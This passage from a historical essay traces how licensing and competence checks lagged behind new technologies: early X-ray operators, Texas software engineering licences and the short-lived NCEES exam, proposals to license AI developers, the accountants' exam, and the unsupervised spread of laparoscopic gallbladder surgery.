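Cancers took longer to appear. Clarence Dally, a glass-blower in Edison's laboratory, began to work with X-rays in 1896, lost both arms to amputation and died in October 1904. Elizabeth Fleischmann-Ascheim, a well-known San Francisco radiographer, died the next year. By 1911 doctors had reported more than fifty cases of cancer from X-rays, and by 1949 at least 65 Americans had died from their work with the rays. That count is probably too low. Herzig points out that the lists of "martyrs" to X-rays left out most of the wives and assistants who had the same exposure, as well as the patients.

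Operators kept using X-rays even when they knew the rays could be harmful. Francis Williams, a Boston physician, told fellow doctors in 1898 that nobody need fear the rays, but he later recalled that he had protected himself from them because they were so penetrating. Mihran Kassabian published a warning about X-ray injuries, took a post in a Philadelphia hospital's X-ray laboratory in 1903 and died of cancer in 1910. Herzig argues that these specialists came to treat injury as proof of devotion to science. Their pride in it helped the field attract recruits and deflect public criticism.

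Precautions spread slowly when no rule required them. *A Timeline of Our Profession*, from the American Registry of Radiologic Technologists, dates the first use of lead shields, aprons and gloves to 1904, after the early deaths. The American Society of Radiologic Technologists says lead aprons and film badges, which record a wearer's exposure, came into widespread use nearly twenty years after Röntgen's discovery.

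### How doctors gained control

Doctors in Europe were early to demand a monopoly on the medical use of X-rays. In 1905 the German Röntgen congress declared that examination and treatment with X-rays were purely medical work. In 1906 the French Academy of Medicine voted that anyone who used X-rays medically without a medical or dental qualification was practising medicine illegally.

A rival proposal before the Academy would have set up special training in X-ray work in France and barred anyone, including doctors, from using the rays on patients without a special diploma. People already established in the work would have kept their positions. Paul Reynier, who introduced the proposal, pointed out that courts had ordered many doctors to pay damages for burns, so a medical degree did not guarantee safety. Most of the Academy preferred to rely on the medical degree. Its vote was an opinion,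 not a law, but the proposal shows that the idea of testing X-ray operators existed sixty years before any American state adopted it.

American hospitals at first employed photographers to take X-rays, because the machines were unreliable and needed constant adjustment. Bishop (2024) argues in *From Photography to Radiology* that physicians displaced the photographers once the machines became more reliable. The new X-ray specialists, called roentgenologists and later radiologists, played down the work of running the machines and presented reading the image as the part that required skill.

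Radiologists compared X-rays to blood tests. A doctor who counts a patient's blood cells gives the patient his opinion and keeps the slide. Radiologists said their patients were also paying for a medical opinion, not for a picture to take home. This argument was very useful because diagnosis already required a medical licence. If reading an X-ray was diagnosis, a photographer who did it for patients was practising medicine without a licence, and no legislature had to pass a law about X-rays.

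The argument covered reading the image but not operating the machine. By the 1910s many doctors had bought their own X-ray equipment, and they soon found that using it took too much of their time. According to ASRT, they handed the work to nurses if they had any, or to receptionists and secretaries, most of whom knew no anatomy. These assistants learned by guesswork, and many died from radiation exposure.

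The doctors' monopoly gave patients some protection from a wrong diagnosis, since a physician is more likely than a photographer to recognise a tumour or a badly set bone. It also protected doctors' fees for reading the images. But it did very little to protect anyone from the rays, because burns came from how the operator ran the tube, and the law set no requirements for that person as long as a doctor was in charge. Doctors also had a reason not to want a test for operators, since it would have forced them to replace cheap office staff with trained technicians.

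### The case records at Pennsylvania Hospital

Medical journals record what doctors said about X-rays but not how often they used them, so Howell turned to the patient records of Pennsylvania Hospital in Philadelphia, which bought an X-ray machine in 1897. He drew a systematic sample of 400 case records from each of four years and counted the patients who had an X-ray. The results are below, with the 95% range of uncertainty in brackets.

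| Year | All patients | Patients with a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.3% (0.4–3.0) | 8.7% (1–28) |
| 1909 | 7.0% (4.7–9.9) | 50% (26–74) |
| 1920 | 16.8% (13.4–20.6) | 100% (77–100) |
| 1925 | 25.3% (21.0–29.8) | 85.7% (57–98) |

Fractures are the best test, because by 1900 medical writers widely agreed that an X-ray was the best way to find one. The older method was to hold the bone on both sides of the suspected break and see whether the pieces moved separately, which hurt. Yet in 1900, at a hospital that already owned an X-ray machine, fewer than one fracture patient in ten had an X-ray. The ranges are wide because each year's sample contained only about 14 to 23 fracture patients, and the apparent fall between 1920 and 1925 is a difference of two patients.

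Howell also measured the time between admission and X-ray. In the early years it averaged 10 or 12 days, so doctors must have decided on the treatment first and looked at the bone afterwards out of curiosity. By 1925 the median wait was well under a day, and doctors were using the image to make the diagnosis. The comparison overstates the change somewhat, because a few very long waits can raise an average but hardly affect a median. X-rays were routine for broken bones by 1920 and a normal part of diagnosis by 1925, when a quarter of all patients had one. Howell found a similar pattern at the New York Hospital.

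No state licensed X-ray operators in these years, so licensing neither slowed nor sped up use of the machine. Howell credits changes inside the hospital for its increased use. Until 1909 the chief medical resident ran the machine along with his many other duties. In 1912 David Bowen took over and made X-rays his career. He had his own department, an assistant from 1919, and a percentage of the fees from paying patients. The hospital also adopted standard forms for test results, so a missing X-ray was obvious in the record.

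The timing only partly fits Howell's explanation. The share of fracture patients who had an X-ray rose from about 9% to 50% by 1909, three years before Bowen's appointment, and the figures don't show when between 1909 and 1920 the rest of the increase came. They do show that the pace of adoption depended on doctors' habits. Doctors agreed in print about the value of X-rays within five years but took about another twenty to use them consistently. Howell says it is much harder to determine whether patients recovered better as a result.

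### Voluntary certificates

In 1920 Ed Jerman and a small group of other X-ray technicians founded a national society in Chicago to exchange technical advice. Two years later the Radiological Society of North America, a radiologists' body, set up a registry for technicians with the support of the technicians' society. The first person to take the registry's exam, Sister Mary Beatrice Merrigan, answered 20 essay questions and submitted 10 X-ray films. The doctors who employed technicians had helped create the exam, but employers could still hire people who had not passed it.

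Radiologists also began to certify one another. Cambridge University examined doctors for a diploma in radiology from July 1920, and in the United States several medical societies founded the American Board of Radiology in 1934. Its certificate let hospitals and referring doctors identify physicians who had trained in the specialty, but any licensed physician could still take and read X-rays without it.

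Voluntary certification reached only part of the workforce. In 1968, 46 years after the registry began, the US Public Health Service estimated that more than 100,000 people operated X-ray equipment and that about 55,000 of them were certified. The technicians' society published its first standard curriculum, which took one year, in 1952.

### The case for physicists and standards

Licences might not have done much good in the early decades, because nobody could measure a dose reliably. Doctors judged exposure by how a chemical pellet changed colour or how the skin reacted. In 1913 Claudius Regaud and Thomas Nogier, two physicians in Lyon, reported that their units were very different from those their colleagues measured in Paris. A board could not have examined operators on the safe dose while clinics disagreed about what a dose was.

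On this view, protection came from physicists and agreed standards. According to National Academies Press' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, the German Röntgen Society issued safety guidelines in 1913, and a British committee followed in 1921. The US National Bureau of Standards began voluntary inspection and calibration of X-ray equipment in 1927. In 1928 an international congress defined the roentgen, a unit of exposure, and an international commission on protection held its first meeting. The commission set a limit for workers of 0.2 roentgens a day in 1934, and the American committee halved that in 1936. Physicists pressed a reluctant medical profession to adopt these standards, according to *Could the Norms for International Radiation Protection Be a Model for Pharmaceuticals*.

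The argument is mostly convincing for the years before 1928. But even without a unit of dose, an exam could have tested whether operators knew to shield the tube and keep their hands out of the beam. The early limits were also far too loose, and later committees tightened them more than tenfold.

The larger gap in the standards was that they limited workers' exposure but not the doses doctors deliberately gave patients. A federal council's guidelines from around 1960 expressly excluded those doses. A patient's exposure depended on the machine and its operator, who could give too high a dose, expose more of the body than necessary, or spoil the film and have to repeat the X-ray.

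### State licences for operators

New York passed the first state licensing law for X-ray technicians in 1964, 68 years after American doctors began using X-rays. The New York State Senate's *Declaration of policy and statement of purpose* (2014) describes the current law's purpose as protecting the public from excessive radiation and from badly performed tests and treatments. The state requires training, experience and an exam, and technologists work under a licensed practitioner.

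By 1970 four states had such a law. In 1968 ASRT had asked the federal government to set standards that would bind every state. Its leaders feared that a shortage of technologists would encourage "diploma mills", schools that graduated people with hardly any training. Its members also stood to gain from a rule that kept out untrained competitors. Opponents kept the bill in committee year after year. Congress passed it in 1981, but states could ignore the standards without penalty.

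In 1985 Margaret Heckler, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, proposed to repeal even that law. She said the main danger of overexposure came from faulty machines, not untrained operators, which was a new form of the physicists' argument. ASRT sued, and the department backed down and sent a model licensing bill to all fifty governors that December. Neither side based its position on a comparison of patients' doses in states with and without licensing, the obvious way to settle the question.

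The number of states that licensed radiographers, the technologists who take X-ray images, rose from nine in 1979 to 33 in 1995. General coverage therefore took between 83 and 99 years. For mammography, Congress instead passed a law in 1992 that set national quality standards and a certification programme for the more than 10,000 facilities that provide breast X-rays. ASRT continued to seek a mandatory national standard for all technologists. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to create one in December 2006, but the House adjourned without a vote, and in 2014 the society turned its efforts back to the states.

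When Idaho passed a licensing law in 2023, Alaska, Missouri and North Carolina were among the states that still did not license X-ray technologists. Many hospitals in those states require the registry's certificate, but a small clinic may still have its receptionist take X-rays.

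## Computers: the attempt to license software engineers, and the accountants' exam

In 1954 General Electric began running payroll on a UNIVAC computer in Louisville, Kentucky, one of the first business uses of a computer in the United States. Computers created a new occupation, programming. No state offered programmers a licence of their own until Texas did in 1998, more than forty years later, and hardly any of them wanted it. Computers also changed the work of accountants, whom states had examined since New York held the first test for certified public accountants (CPAs) in 1896.

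### Texas recognises software engineering

Texas set up its engineering board in 1937, after an explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. State law reserved both the practice of engineering and the title "engineer" for licence holders. By the 1990s many programmers had "software engineer" on their business cards, and some phoned the board to ask whether that was legal.

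The Texas Board of Professional Engineers (1998) proposed in its spring newsletter to recognise software engineering as a distinct discipline, and it adopted the rule that June. No exam in the subject existed, so the board admitted only people with long experience. John Speed, the board's executive director when it made the rule, wrote in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999) that applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 for those with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. He added that Texas had already licensed some software specialists for almost four decades as electrical, industrial or control-system engineers.

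The licence was never meant for most programmers. Speed limited it to work that needs an engineering education. That included software for a mechanical device or a power system, and it was illegal to offer to write such software for clients without a licence. It usually excluded financial and business systems, even though a fault in one could cost the public a great deal of money. A programmer who called that work "software engineering" could still break the law on titles.

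### Why computer scientists opposed it

The Texas board asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to help define an exam. In May 1999 the council of the ACM, whose members include many academic computer scientists, voted to oppose licensing as premature and unlikely to improve software. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to the licence.

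The ACM objected that software engineers could get a licence only by qualifying as professional engineers, which meant passing a general exam with questions on fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Licensing them would also mean assuring the public that they could produce reliable software, and the ACM's council thought nobody yet knew enough to give that assurance.

An ACM task force unanimously rejected licensing engineers who work on software that can kill people, where the case for licensing was strongest, its chairs reported in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson 2002). Examiners typically took three years to update a licensing exam, too slow for much of computing. Most states granted the licence for life, so somebody who had learned nothing since 1970 would keep it. After legal challenges from candidates, examiners had also switched entirely to multiple-choice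 questions, which the task force doubted could measure skill with safety-critical systems.

Supporters of licensing included the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the IEEE's American branch and the IEEE Computer Society. In a Computer Society survey, two-thirds of software engineers in industry favoured a licensing exam. NSPE represents licensed engineers and has an interest in increasing their number, but the survey suggests that the idea also had support outside the engineering establishment. That support turned out to be a poor guide to how many people would sit the exam.

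### The exam, 2013 to 2019

In 2006 Texas stopped granting licences on experience alone. Software engineers then had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering, which "effectively cut off the path" for them, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Supporters formed a consortium in 2007 to press for a software engineering exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) agreed in August 2009, after ten state boards had written in support. Texas was still the only American jurisdiction that licensed software engineers in 2012, according to NSPE's *Software Engineering PE Exam Set to Launch in 2013* (2012).

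The examiners first surveyed many practitioners about the tasks they performed and the knowledge they needed, and specialists then wrote questions to match. *Professional Licensure for Software Engineers* (Thornton, 2012) lists the largest topics by weight: requirements (what a program must do), 17.5%; safety, security and privacy, 15%; design, 13.75%; and testing, 12.5%. Most of the rest covered construction, maintenance and quality control. Thornton also tried to reassure programmers who feared for their jobs. He thought boards might care who wrote a nuclear plant's control software but were unlikely to care who wrote a crossword app.

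Shortly before the first sitting in April 2013, NSPE predicted that the exam would open a path to licensure for "thousands of software engineers". In April 2015, 18 people sat it and 12 passed, assuming all were first-time candidates. That month 1,464 people sat the exams in electrical and computer engineering, according to IEEE-USA InSight. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reported that the software exam had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 37 in agricultural and biological engineering and 317 in chemical engineering.

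NCEES counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings, an average of 16 a year nationwide. Its rules call for a review when an exam draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. A committee reviewed the exam in January 2018 and recommended ending it. The directors agreed in February, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

Software engineers can still become licensed through the computer engineering exam. Aaron Collins, an engineering dean who sits on the licensing committee of the IEEE's American branch, recommends this route to those who can first pass the general engineering exam. He said the general exam was one obstacle to the software licence, because many competent software engineers have never studied its subjects.

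### Why so few people needed the licence

Nearly every state lets companies' own employees practise engineering without a licence, under what engineers call the industrial exemption. Texas adopted its version in 1965, at the request of companies that found the earlier rule too restrictive. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* now lists computer software among the exempt products. Employees who help design the software their company sells need no licence unless they offer engineering services to the public. Knight and Leveson concluded that virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software was exempt. The licensing requirement therefore applied to consultants but not to large manufacturers, whose products could hurt far more people.

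Engineers seek licences when the law requires a licensed engineer's seal on drawings. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers were licensed, because state agencies will not approve plans for roads and public buildings without a licensed engineer's signature. The share was 10% among electrical engineers, who mostly work for manufacturers. Hardly any law required a licensed engineer to approve a computer program. However, the Texas act lets the board demand a licensed engineer's seal on particular manufactured products if public safety requires it, and this power is broad enough to cover the software in a medical device.

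Employers did not ask for the licence either. Four years after the Texas rule, two computer science professors wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it. They had opposed licensing from the start, but their account agrees with the exam figures. The only change they reported was that Rice had renamed its software engineering course "software construction".

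Britain had tried a voluntary version from about 1990, when software engineers could become Chartered Engineers on the same terms as civil engineers, without an exam in thermodynamics. Trevor Burridge, a freelance consultant, found in a short account accompanying Speed's article that few British developers bothered, because employers advertised for particular programming languages and did not care about the title. Ontario judged software specialists case by case until it announced uniform criteria in 1999. By 2002 it had licensed about 300, most of them engineers from neighbouring fields with little training in computer science.

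The British case suggests that a better exam would not have saved the American licence. Tim Miller, who directed exam services at NCEES, came closer to the cause when he told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates if boards were not regulating the profession. Fast-changing knowledge does not fully explain the failure, since medicine also changes quickly and doctors still get licences because they may not practise without one. The software exam also dealt mostly with requirements, testing and design, which change more slowly than programming languages do.

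### Would a licence have made software safer?

Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. Its makers had replaced an earlier model's mechanical safeguards with software. One fault appeared only when an operator corrected an entry very quickly. A single programmer had written the code that controlled the beam. No law set a minimum standard for that programmer, just as none had for the people who operated early X-ray machines.

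David Parnas, a Canadian software engineer and professor, has long argued for licensing. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, cites the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed hundreds of people and led to the fleet being grounded for about two years. He wants an agreed list of what a developer must be able to do, degree courses that teach it, and a board that can discipline people. He says none of this will matter without a law that reserves certain software for licence holders. He thinks the reasoning behind licensing electricians applies to software too.

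Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents with Clark Turner, co-chaired the task force that rejected licensing. She and Knight argued that an exam testing for minimal competence would do little to improve the quality of dangerous systems, which need specialist knowledge. The licence would not show that its holder had that knowledge either, since most states license everyone as a "professional engineer" and leave each engineer to judge what work he is competent to do. They preferred a mixture of remedies, including government oversight, standards, pressure from insurers, and inspection of the software itself.

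The 737 MAX supports parts of both arguments. On both flights that crashed, the software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from one sensor. An exam on writing code would not have caught this error, because it lay in the decision about what the system should do. The software exam's largest topic, requirements, did cover that kind of decision. The licensing law then in force would not have applied to Boeing's designers, because they were employees of a manufacturer. But the remedy that Leveson and Knight preferred had also failed, because the Federal Aviation Administration had approved the aircraft.

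Parnas's better argument is that licensed engineers must put public safety ahead of their employer's profit, and he writes that some employers will not like this. An engineer who could lose his licence for approving an unsafe design has a reason to refuse, and his manager has a reason to listen. Licensing would therefore protect the public even if the exam were poor, but it would also bring lawsuits. American courts had rejected malpractice claims against programmers partly because programming was not a licensed profession, and Knight and Leveson warned that a licence would change that. They feared that engineers would face insurance premiums, which ran as high as $50,000 a year in some professions, and that juries would shape engineering practice.

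### Proposals to license AI developers

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2023) revived the idea for artificial intelligence in *Setting a Higher Bar*, which proposed that anyone who builds AI systems should need a licence. An independent board of AI engineers would set the educational requirements, write codes of practice and punish those who broke them. Sharma welcomes the malpractice suits that the ACM's task force feared. In her view, courts would judge engineers by their profession's standards, employers would probably pay for the insurance, and engineers could use the threat of a lawsuit to resist unsafe deadlines.

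Her comparison with older professions is weaker than it looks. She describes licensing as the familiar system in engineering, from civil to electrical, but nine in ten electrical engineers had no licence when the task force counted them. AI developers also work mostly for companies that sell products, the group the industrial exemption was written for. Her plan would work only if legislators refused to extend that exemption to AI. They would also have to settle who counts as building AI, a question she would leave to the new board. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he could see the appeal of such a licence but it had "never seemed feasible".

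In Britain the campaign came from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, after the Post Office prosecuted many sub-postmasters for fraud on evidence from a faulty accounting system. Some went to prison while senior officials knew the system had severe problems. UKAuthority reported that BCS wanted a licence for every technologist in a high-stakes AI role and safe channels for whistleblowers. BCS asked for a public register in its manifesto for the 2024 general election, and according to UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off*, it promised to revoke the chartered status of any member who broke its code.

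A survey of more than 2,000 British adults for BCS found that 82% wanted people in high-impact AI roles to be professionally registered. The Engineering Council reported that half thought an independent body such as BCS should uphold the standards. BCS awards professional titles and would gain from compulsory registration. Respondents did not have to weigh a register against higher prices or slower products, so their answers show goodwill towards the idea more than demand for a particular law.

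Neither the American nor the British proposal has become law. A New York bill that reached the Senate floor in March 2026 would let people sue over chatbots that pose as doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals, according to its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*. The law firm Dechert says whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot would be liable. The bill does not address the credentials of AI developers.

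### The accountants' exam

Accountants, unlike software engineers, already had a task that the law reserved for them. Anyone may keep a company's books or build a spreadsheet, but states allow only licensed CPAs to sign an audit report, the formal opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair. Since the 1930s, federal securities law has required audited accounts from companies that sell shares to the public. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the exam that every state uses.

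The exam was slow to let candidates use the tools of the job.

| Tool | On sale or in business use | In candidates' hands at the exam | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1954 | 2004 | 50 |
| Pocket electronic calculator | about 1972 | 1994 | about 22 |
| Spreadsheet program | 1979 | 2004 (a basic one), 2018 (Excel) | 25 to 39 |

Candidates for the accountants' exam did their arithmetic by hand until May 1994, when the AICPA began to hand out calculators. Accountants had used adding machines since the late nineteenth century. Candidates still wrote their answers on paper, at sittings held twice a year, until April 2004. The exam then moved to computers at test centres and added simulations, in which a candidate works through a client's documents. The first computer version had its own simple spreadsheet. Candidates got Microsoft Excel in 2018, after accountants had used it for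 about thirty years.

The table makes the profession look slower than it was, because the exam covered computers before candidates could use them. By the 1970s it included written questions on how a client should control its data processing. Accounting firms had adapted even earlier. In 1967 Haskins & Sells introduced Auditape, a set of programs that let auditors who weren't programmers pull records from a client's computer files and test them.

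In December 1974 the AICPA issued the first binding rule on auditors and computers, a standard that required auditors to consider a client's computer processing when they judged its internal controls. The year before, investigators had exposed the Equity Funding Corporation, an insurer that had used computers to help it invent tens of thousands of policies. The standard came 20 years after General Electric computerized its payroll. Unlike a change to the exam, it applied to CPAs who had already qualified.

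Firms filled the gap by training their own staff. Junior employees without a licence could run the new software, and a licensed partner reviewed their work and signed the report, so the signature rule did little to delay the use of computers in auditing. The partner who signed was answerable for the result, whichever tools the staff had used, and could lose his licence. Signatures did not guarantee good audits. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 despite clean reports from its licensed auditors, Congress tightened the rule and required firms that audit public companies to register with a new oversight board.

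The exam changed again in January 2024. Every candidate now takes three core sections and chooses a fourth from three options, one of which covers information systems and data security. Candidates who choose tax planning instead receive the same licence and can also sign audits of companies that keep all their records on computers.

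## Laparoscopic surgery: a technique that spread before surgeons had to show competence

Microelectronics made keyhole surgery practical by providing a small video camera. Doctors had long been able to look into the abdomen through a laparoscope, a thin telescope pushed through a small cut. But only one person at a time could use its eyepiece until the first solid-state camera appeared in the early 1980s, according to *Laparoscopic Approach to Rectal Cancer*. With the picture on a television screen, a whole team could follow the operation and help. American surgeons then adopted the technique in large numbers, often before anyone had checked their skill. Researchers later counted the injuries, something nobody had done for the patients of untrained X-ray operators.

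The technique spread first through gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, one of the most common operations in North America. *Technological Change in “Ordinary Medicine”* (Tang, 2020) reports that the older operation needed a cut of three to six inches, up to a week in hospital and up to seven weeks of recovery. With a laparoscope, surgeons worked through three or four half-inch cuts, and patients were usually back to normal within a week. But surgeons could no longer touch the organs or see them directly. They watched a flat picture and moved long instruments from outside the body, so even those who had removed thousands of gallbladders had to learn new basic movements.

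### From a trade-show video to 80% of operations

Erich Mühe, a German surgeon, removed a gallbladder through an endoscope in 1985, and Philippe Mouret performed the first video-assisted operation in France in 1987, according to *A History of Cholecystectomy* (Anwar and Pappas, 2026). American surgeons followed in 1988. Most surgeons learned of the operation from videos in congress exhibition halls rather than from journals. In October 1989 the Nashville surgeons Eddie Reddick and Douglas Olsen showed their video at the annual congress of the American College of Surgeons and announced a training course. It filled quickly, and the first formal course ran that November, according to the College's *Surgical societies seek control of the “laparoscopic revolution”*.

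The videos made the operation look easier than it was. Olsen told Tang that for every metal clip the early instruments fired properly, four or five shot across the abdomen, and that he and his colleagues had edited out the misfires.

Surgeons paid $3,000 for two days of lectures and practice on pigs in Nashville, or $1,000 to watch Reddick operate for a day. By February 1990 Reddick said he had trained more than 500. U.S. Surgical, an instrument maker, helped him and another surgeon, William Saye, open a training centre in Georgia. The company paid the tuition for empty places, and its sales staff recruited surgeons to fill them. The centre trained more than 1,300 surgeons between June and December 1990. In other places trainees practised by picking seeds out of cantaloupes, and some courses used no animals.

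Surgeons who waited could lose business. Hospitals advertised the new operation heavily, though the profession had considered such publicity improper only a decade earlier. Some patients put off treatment until a local surgeon could offer the operation, and others travelled to another state for it. A surgeon in Ozark, Alabama, spent months on waiting lists for a course and for instruments, and lost patients to a hospital in a nearby town before he could offer the operation. By 1993, surgeons in the United States and Canada were doing at least 80% of gallbladder removals with a laparoscope.

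### What the licence allowed and the hospital could stop

None of these surgeons needed a new licence, because a medical licence does not list the operations a surgeon may perform. Unlike a new drug, the new operation did not need approval from a government agency either.

The only check was hospital privileges, the permission a hospital gives a surgeon to perform each procedure. A hospital could have barred surgeons from its operating room until they had done a certain number of supervised operations. But the committees that granted privileges often included the surgeons who wanted to offer the operation, or their close colleagues, and the hospital stood to gain patients. A strict hospital could also lose patients to a less strict one nearby.

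Many hospitals may not have realized they needed to decide whether laparoscopic surgery required separate privileges. New operations were usually small variations on old ones, so privileges for gallbladder surgery seemed to cover the new method too. In one New York case, a surgeon injured a woman's bowel, and the hospital had no information showing that he had trained in laparoscopy. It set qualifications for the operation five months later.

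Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied surgeons who took up the operation in 1989 or early 1990. Of these surgeons, 35% performed their first one without ever having assisted a more experienced colleague, and 58% had no such colleague present.

Tang notes that the surgeons who developed metal implants for broken bones in the 1960s controlled access to the equipment and could insist on proper training. The makers of laparoscopic instruments could also have restricted access, but several companies competed to sell them, and none asked buyers to prove that they could operate.

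The surgical societies saw the danger early but had no power over hospitals. The Society of American Gastrointestinal Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) planned to train a small group of academic surgeons first, who would then teach everyone else, but private courses quickly overtook the plan. In May 1990 SAGES published guidance on hospital privileges that recommended hands-on practice and observing a real operation, but only suggested that a new user's first cases might be supervised.

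The American College of Surgeons advised that only surgeons qualified to do open gallbladder removal should do the laparoscopic version. This protected patients, because a surgeon may have to open the abdomen if something goes wrong. It also protected surgeons from competition from gynaecologists and gastroenterologists, who already knew how to use similar instruments. In March 1991 an American Medical Association panel judged the operation safe and effective, although no trial had compared it with open surgery and almost nothing had been published on complication rates. *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1991) reports that 35 of the 40 panellists nevertheless stressed practice on animals and expert supervision of a surgeon's first operations on patients.

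Laparoscopy had already spread among gynaecologists in much the same way. Thousands of them were sterilising women by laparoscope by the mid-1970s, but their certifying board did not require residency programmes to vouch for trainees' skill until 1982. Hulka and Levy say in *Teaching and credentialing* that medical organisations avoided testing doctors who had already qualified, partly because they feared rejected applicants would sue.

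### New York's fifteen operations

New York's hospitals reported 128 incidents with the operation between the autumn of 1990 and March 1992, including six deaths. One patient, a 66-year-old woman, bled to death after a surgeon who had learned the technique in a one-day seminar punctured her aorta.

On June 12, 1992, the state Department of Health issued guidelines to hospitals on who could have privileges for the operation. A surgeon had to assist an already privileged colleague in at least five operations, then perform at least ten more under a privileged colleague's supervision. According to Hulka and Levy, this was the first time an American state had imposed training guidelines in surgery. The guidelines were issued about four years after the first American operation and nearly two years after reports of injuries began.

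It is less clear how binding the guidelines were. Tang describes them as mandatory. *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bernard and Hartman, 1993) describes a memorandum that advised hospitals to pay closer attention to training and reminded their trustees of a duty they already had. In both accounts, the state acted through hospitals and did not change the medical licence.

The guidelines came too late for most surgeons, because about 80% of American gallbladder removals were already laparoscopic by 1992. A typical surgeon had done his riskiest operations unsupervised and could now supervise latecomers. The president of SAGES called New York's action a "wake-up call" and warned that governments would take over credentialing if surgeons did not act. SAGES issued stricter guidance that October, but compliance remained voluntary. In *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, Gibbs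 and Auerbach could not say how much the societies' guidelines influenced hospitals, so no year can be given for when most American surgeons had to meet such conditions.

### The learning curve

Researchers most often counted injuries to the bile ducts, which carry bile from the liver to the gut. To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the short cystic duct that joins it to the main bile duct. A surgeon working from a flat screen and an unfamiliar angle can easily mistake the main duct for the cystic duct and cut it instead. Patients with a serious injury usually need another operation to rebuild the duct. Bile duct injuries occurred in about 0.1% to 0.2% of open gallbladder removals.

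*Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993) was based on a survey of the heads of surgery at 4,292 American hospitals. The 1,750 who replied reported 77,604 operations, with bile duct injuries in 0.6%, or about 470 patients. At the open-surgery rate, there would have been roughly 80 to 155. The injury rate was significantly lower in hospitals that had done more than 100 of the operations. Surgeons noticed half of the injuries only after the operation had ended. Of the 33 deaths, 18 resulted from injuries during surgery. The true figures were probably worse, because fewer than half of the hospitals replied and the department heads were reporting on their own staff.

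The Southern Surgeons Club, a group from both academic and private hospitals, set up a registry and published its first results in 1991. *The Learning-Curve for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Meyers, 1995) then analysed 8,839 operations by 55 of the club's members, 13 of whom had caused a total of 15 bile duct injuries. Of the several possible explanations it tested, only the surgeon's experience with the operation made a significant difference. In Belgium, *The dramatic reality of biliary tract injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Gigot, Etienne and colleagues, 1997) used an anonymous survey to study the results of ordinary community surgeons, because most earlier reports came from specialist centres.

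| Surgeons | Bile duct injuries early on | Bile duct injuries later |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Surgeons Club, 1991 (1,518 operations) | 2.2% in each group's first 13 operations | 0.1% after that |
| Southern Surgeons Club, 1995 (model based on 8,839 operations) | 1.7% at a surgeon's first operation | 0.17% at the 50th |
| Belgian survey, 1997 | 1.3% before 50 operations | 0.35% after that |

According to the 1995 analysis, 90% of the injuries occurred within a surgeon's first 30 operations. Gibbs and Auerbach treat this as a prediction from the model, which makes sense because 90% of 15 injuries is not a whole number. If each of the 55 surgeons did at least 30 operations, the figure implies an injury rate of about 0.8% in those early cases and almost zero afterwards. These percentages are uncertain because there were so few injuries, but the Belgian survey also found a steep fall with experience.

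These studies show that practice reduced the risk, but they do not show that supervision did. The best evidence on supervision comes from a Japanese comparison of two groups of eight surgeons, which Gibbs and Auerbach review. One group performed ten supervised operations during training, and the other had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, major complications (bleeding, bile duct injury or leaking bile) occurred in 0.5% of the first group's operations and 2% of the second's. The groups were small, the surgeons reported their own complications, and Gibbs and Auerbach do not mention random assignment. Still, the comparison tested almost exactly what New York had just asked hospitals to require.

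Supervision would not have prevented every injury. Belgian surgeons who had done more than 100 operations still injured some patients. *Bile duct injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Archer, 2001) surveyed American surgeons who had learned the technique after their residency, the years of supervised hospital training that follow medical school. Only 40% of the injuries they reported came in their first 50 operations, and 30% came after they had done more than 200. That early share is much smaller than the Southern Surgeons Club's 90%, probably because the surgeons Archer surveyed had been operating for longer. The 90% figure describes the first few years after a technique arrives, so a rule about a surgeon's first 15 operations would prevent a smaller share of injuries over a whole career.

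### Whether patients gained anyway

Defenders of the rapid spread can point out that the new operation was better for most patients. Trials eventually confirmed that it caused less illness after surgery than the open operation. Terblanche wrote in *Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (1991) that patients could return to work within a week instead of the usual six. One surgeon told Tang that he found the operation inelegant when he first watched colleagues perform it, but that the next day their patients looked far better than patients did after open surgery.

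The death rate for open and laparoscopic gallbladder removals combined also fell by a third, from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992, according to *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994), which used discharge records from all 54 of the state's acute-care hospitals. But surgeons were also doing 28% more of the operations, and the total number of deaths did not change significantly. Some of the fall in the death rate may have come from a change in the patients. Those who had the laparoscopic operation tended to be younger and less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder, and many of the additional patients probably had milder symptoms that they would previously have lived with.

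Although the number of deaths did not change, more people were freed of painful gallstones, and most of them recovered quickly. The lower death rate per operation does not measure lives saved, and it does not justify letting surgeons start unsupervised, since supervised surgeons could have offered the same operation.

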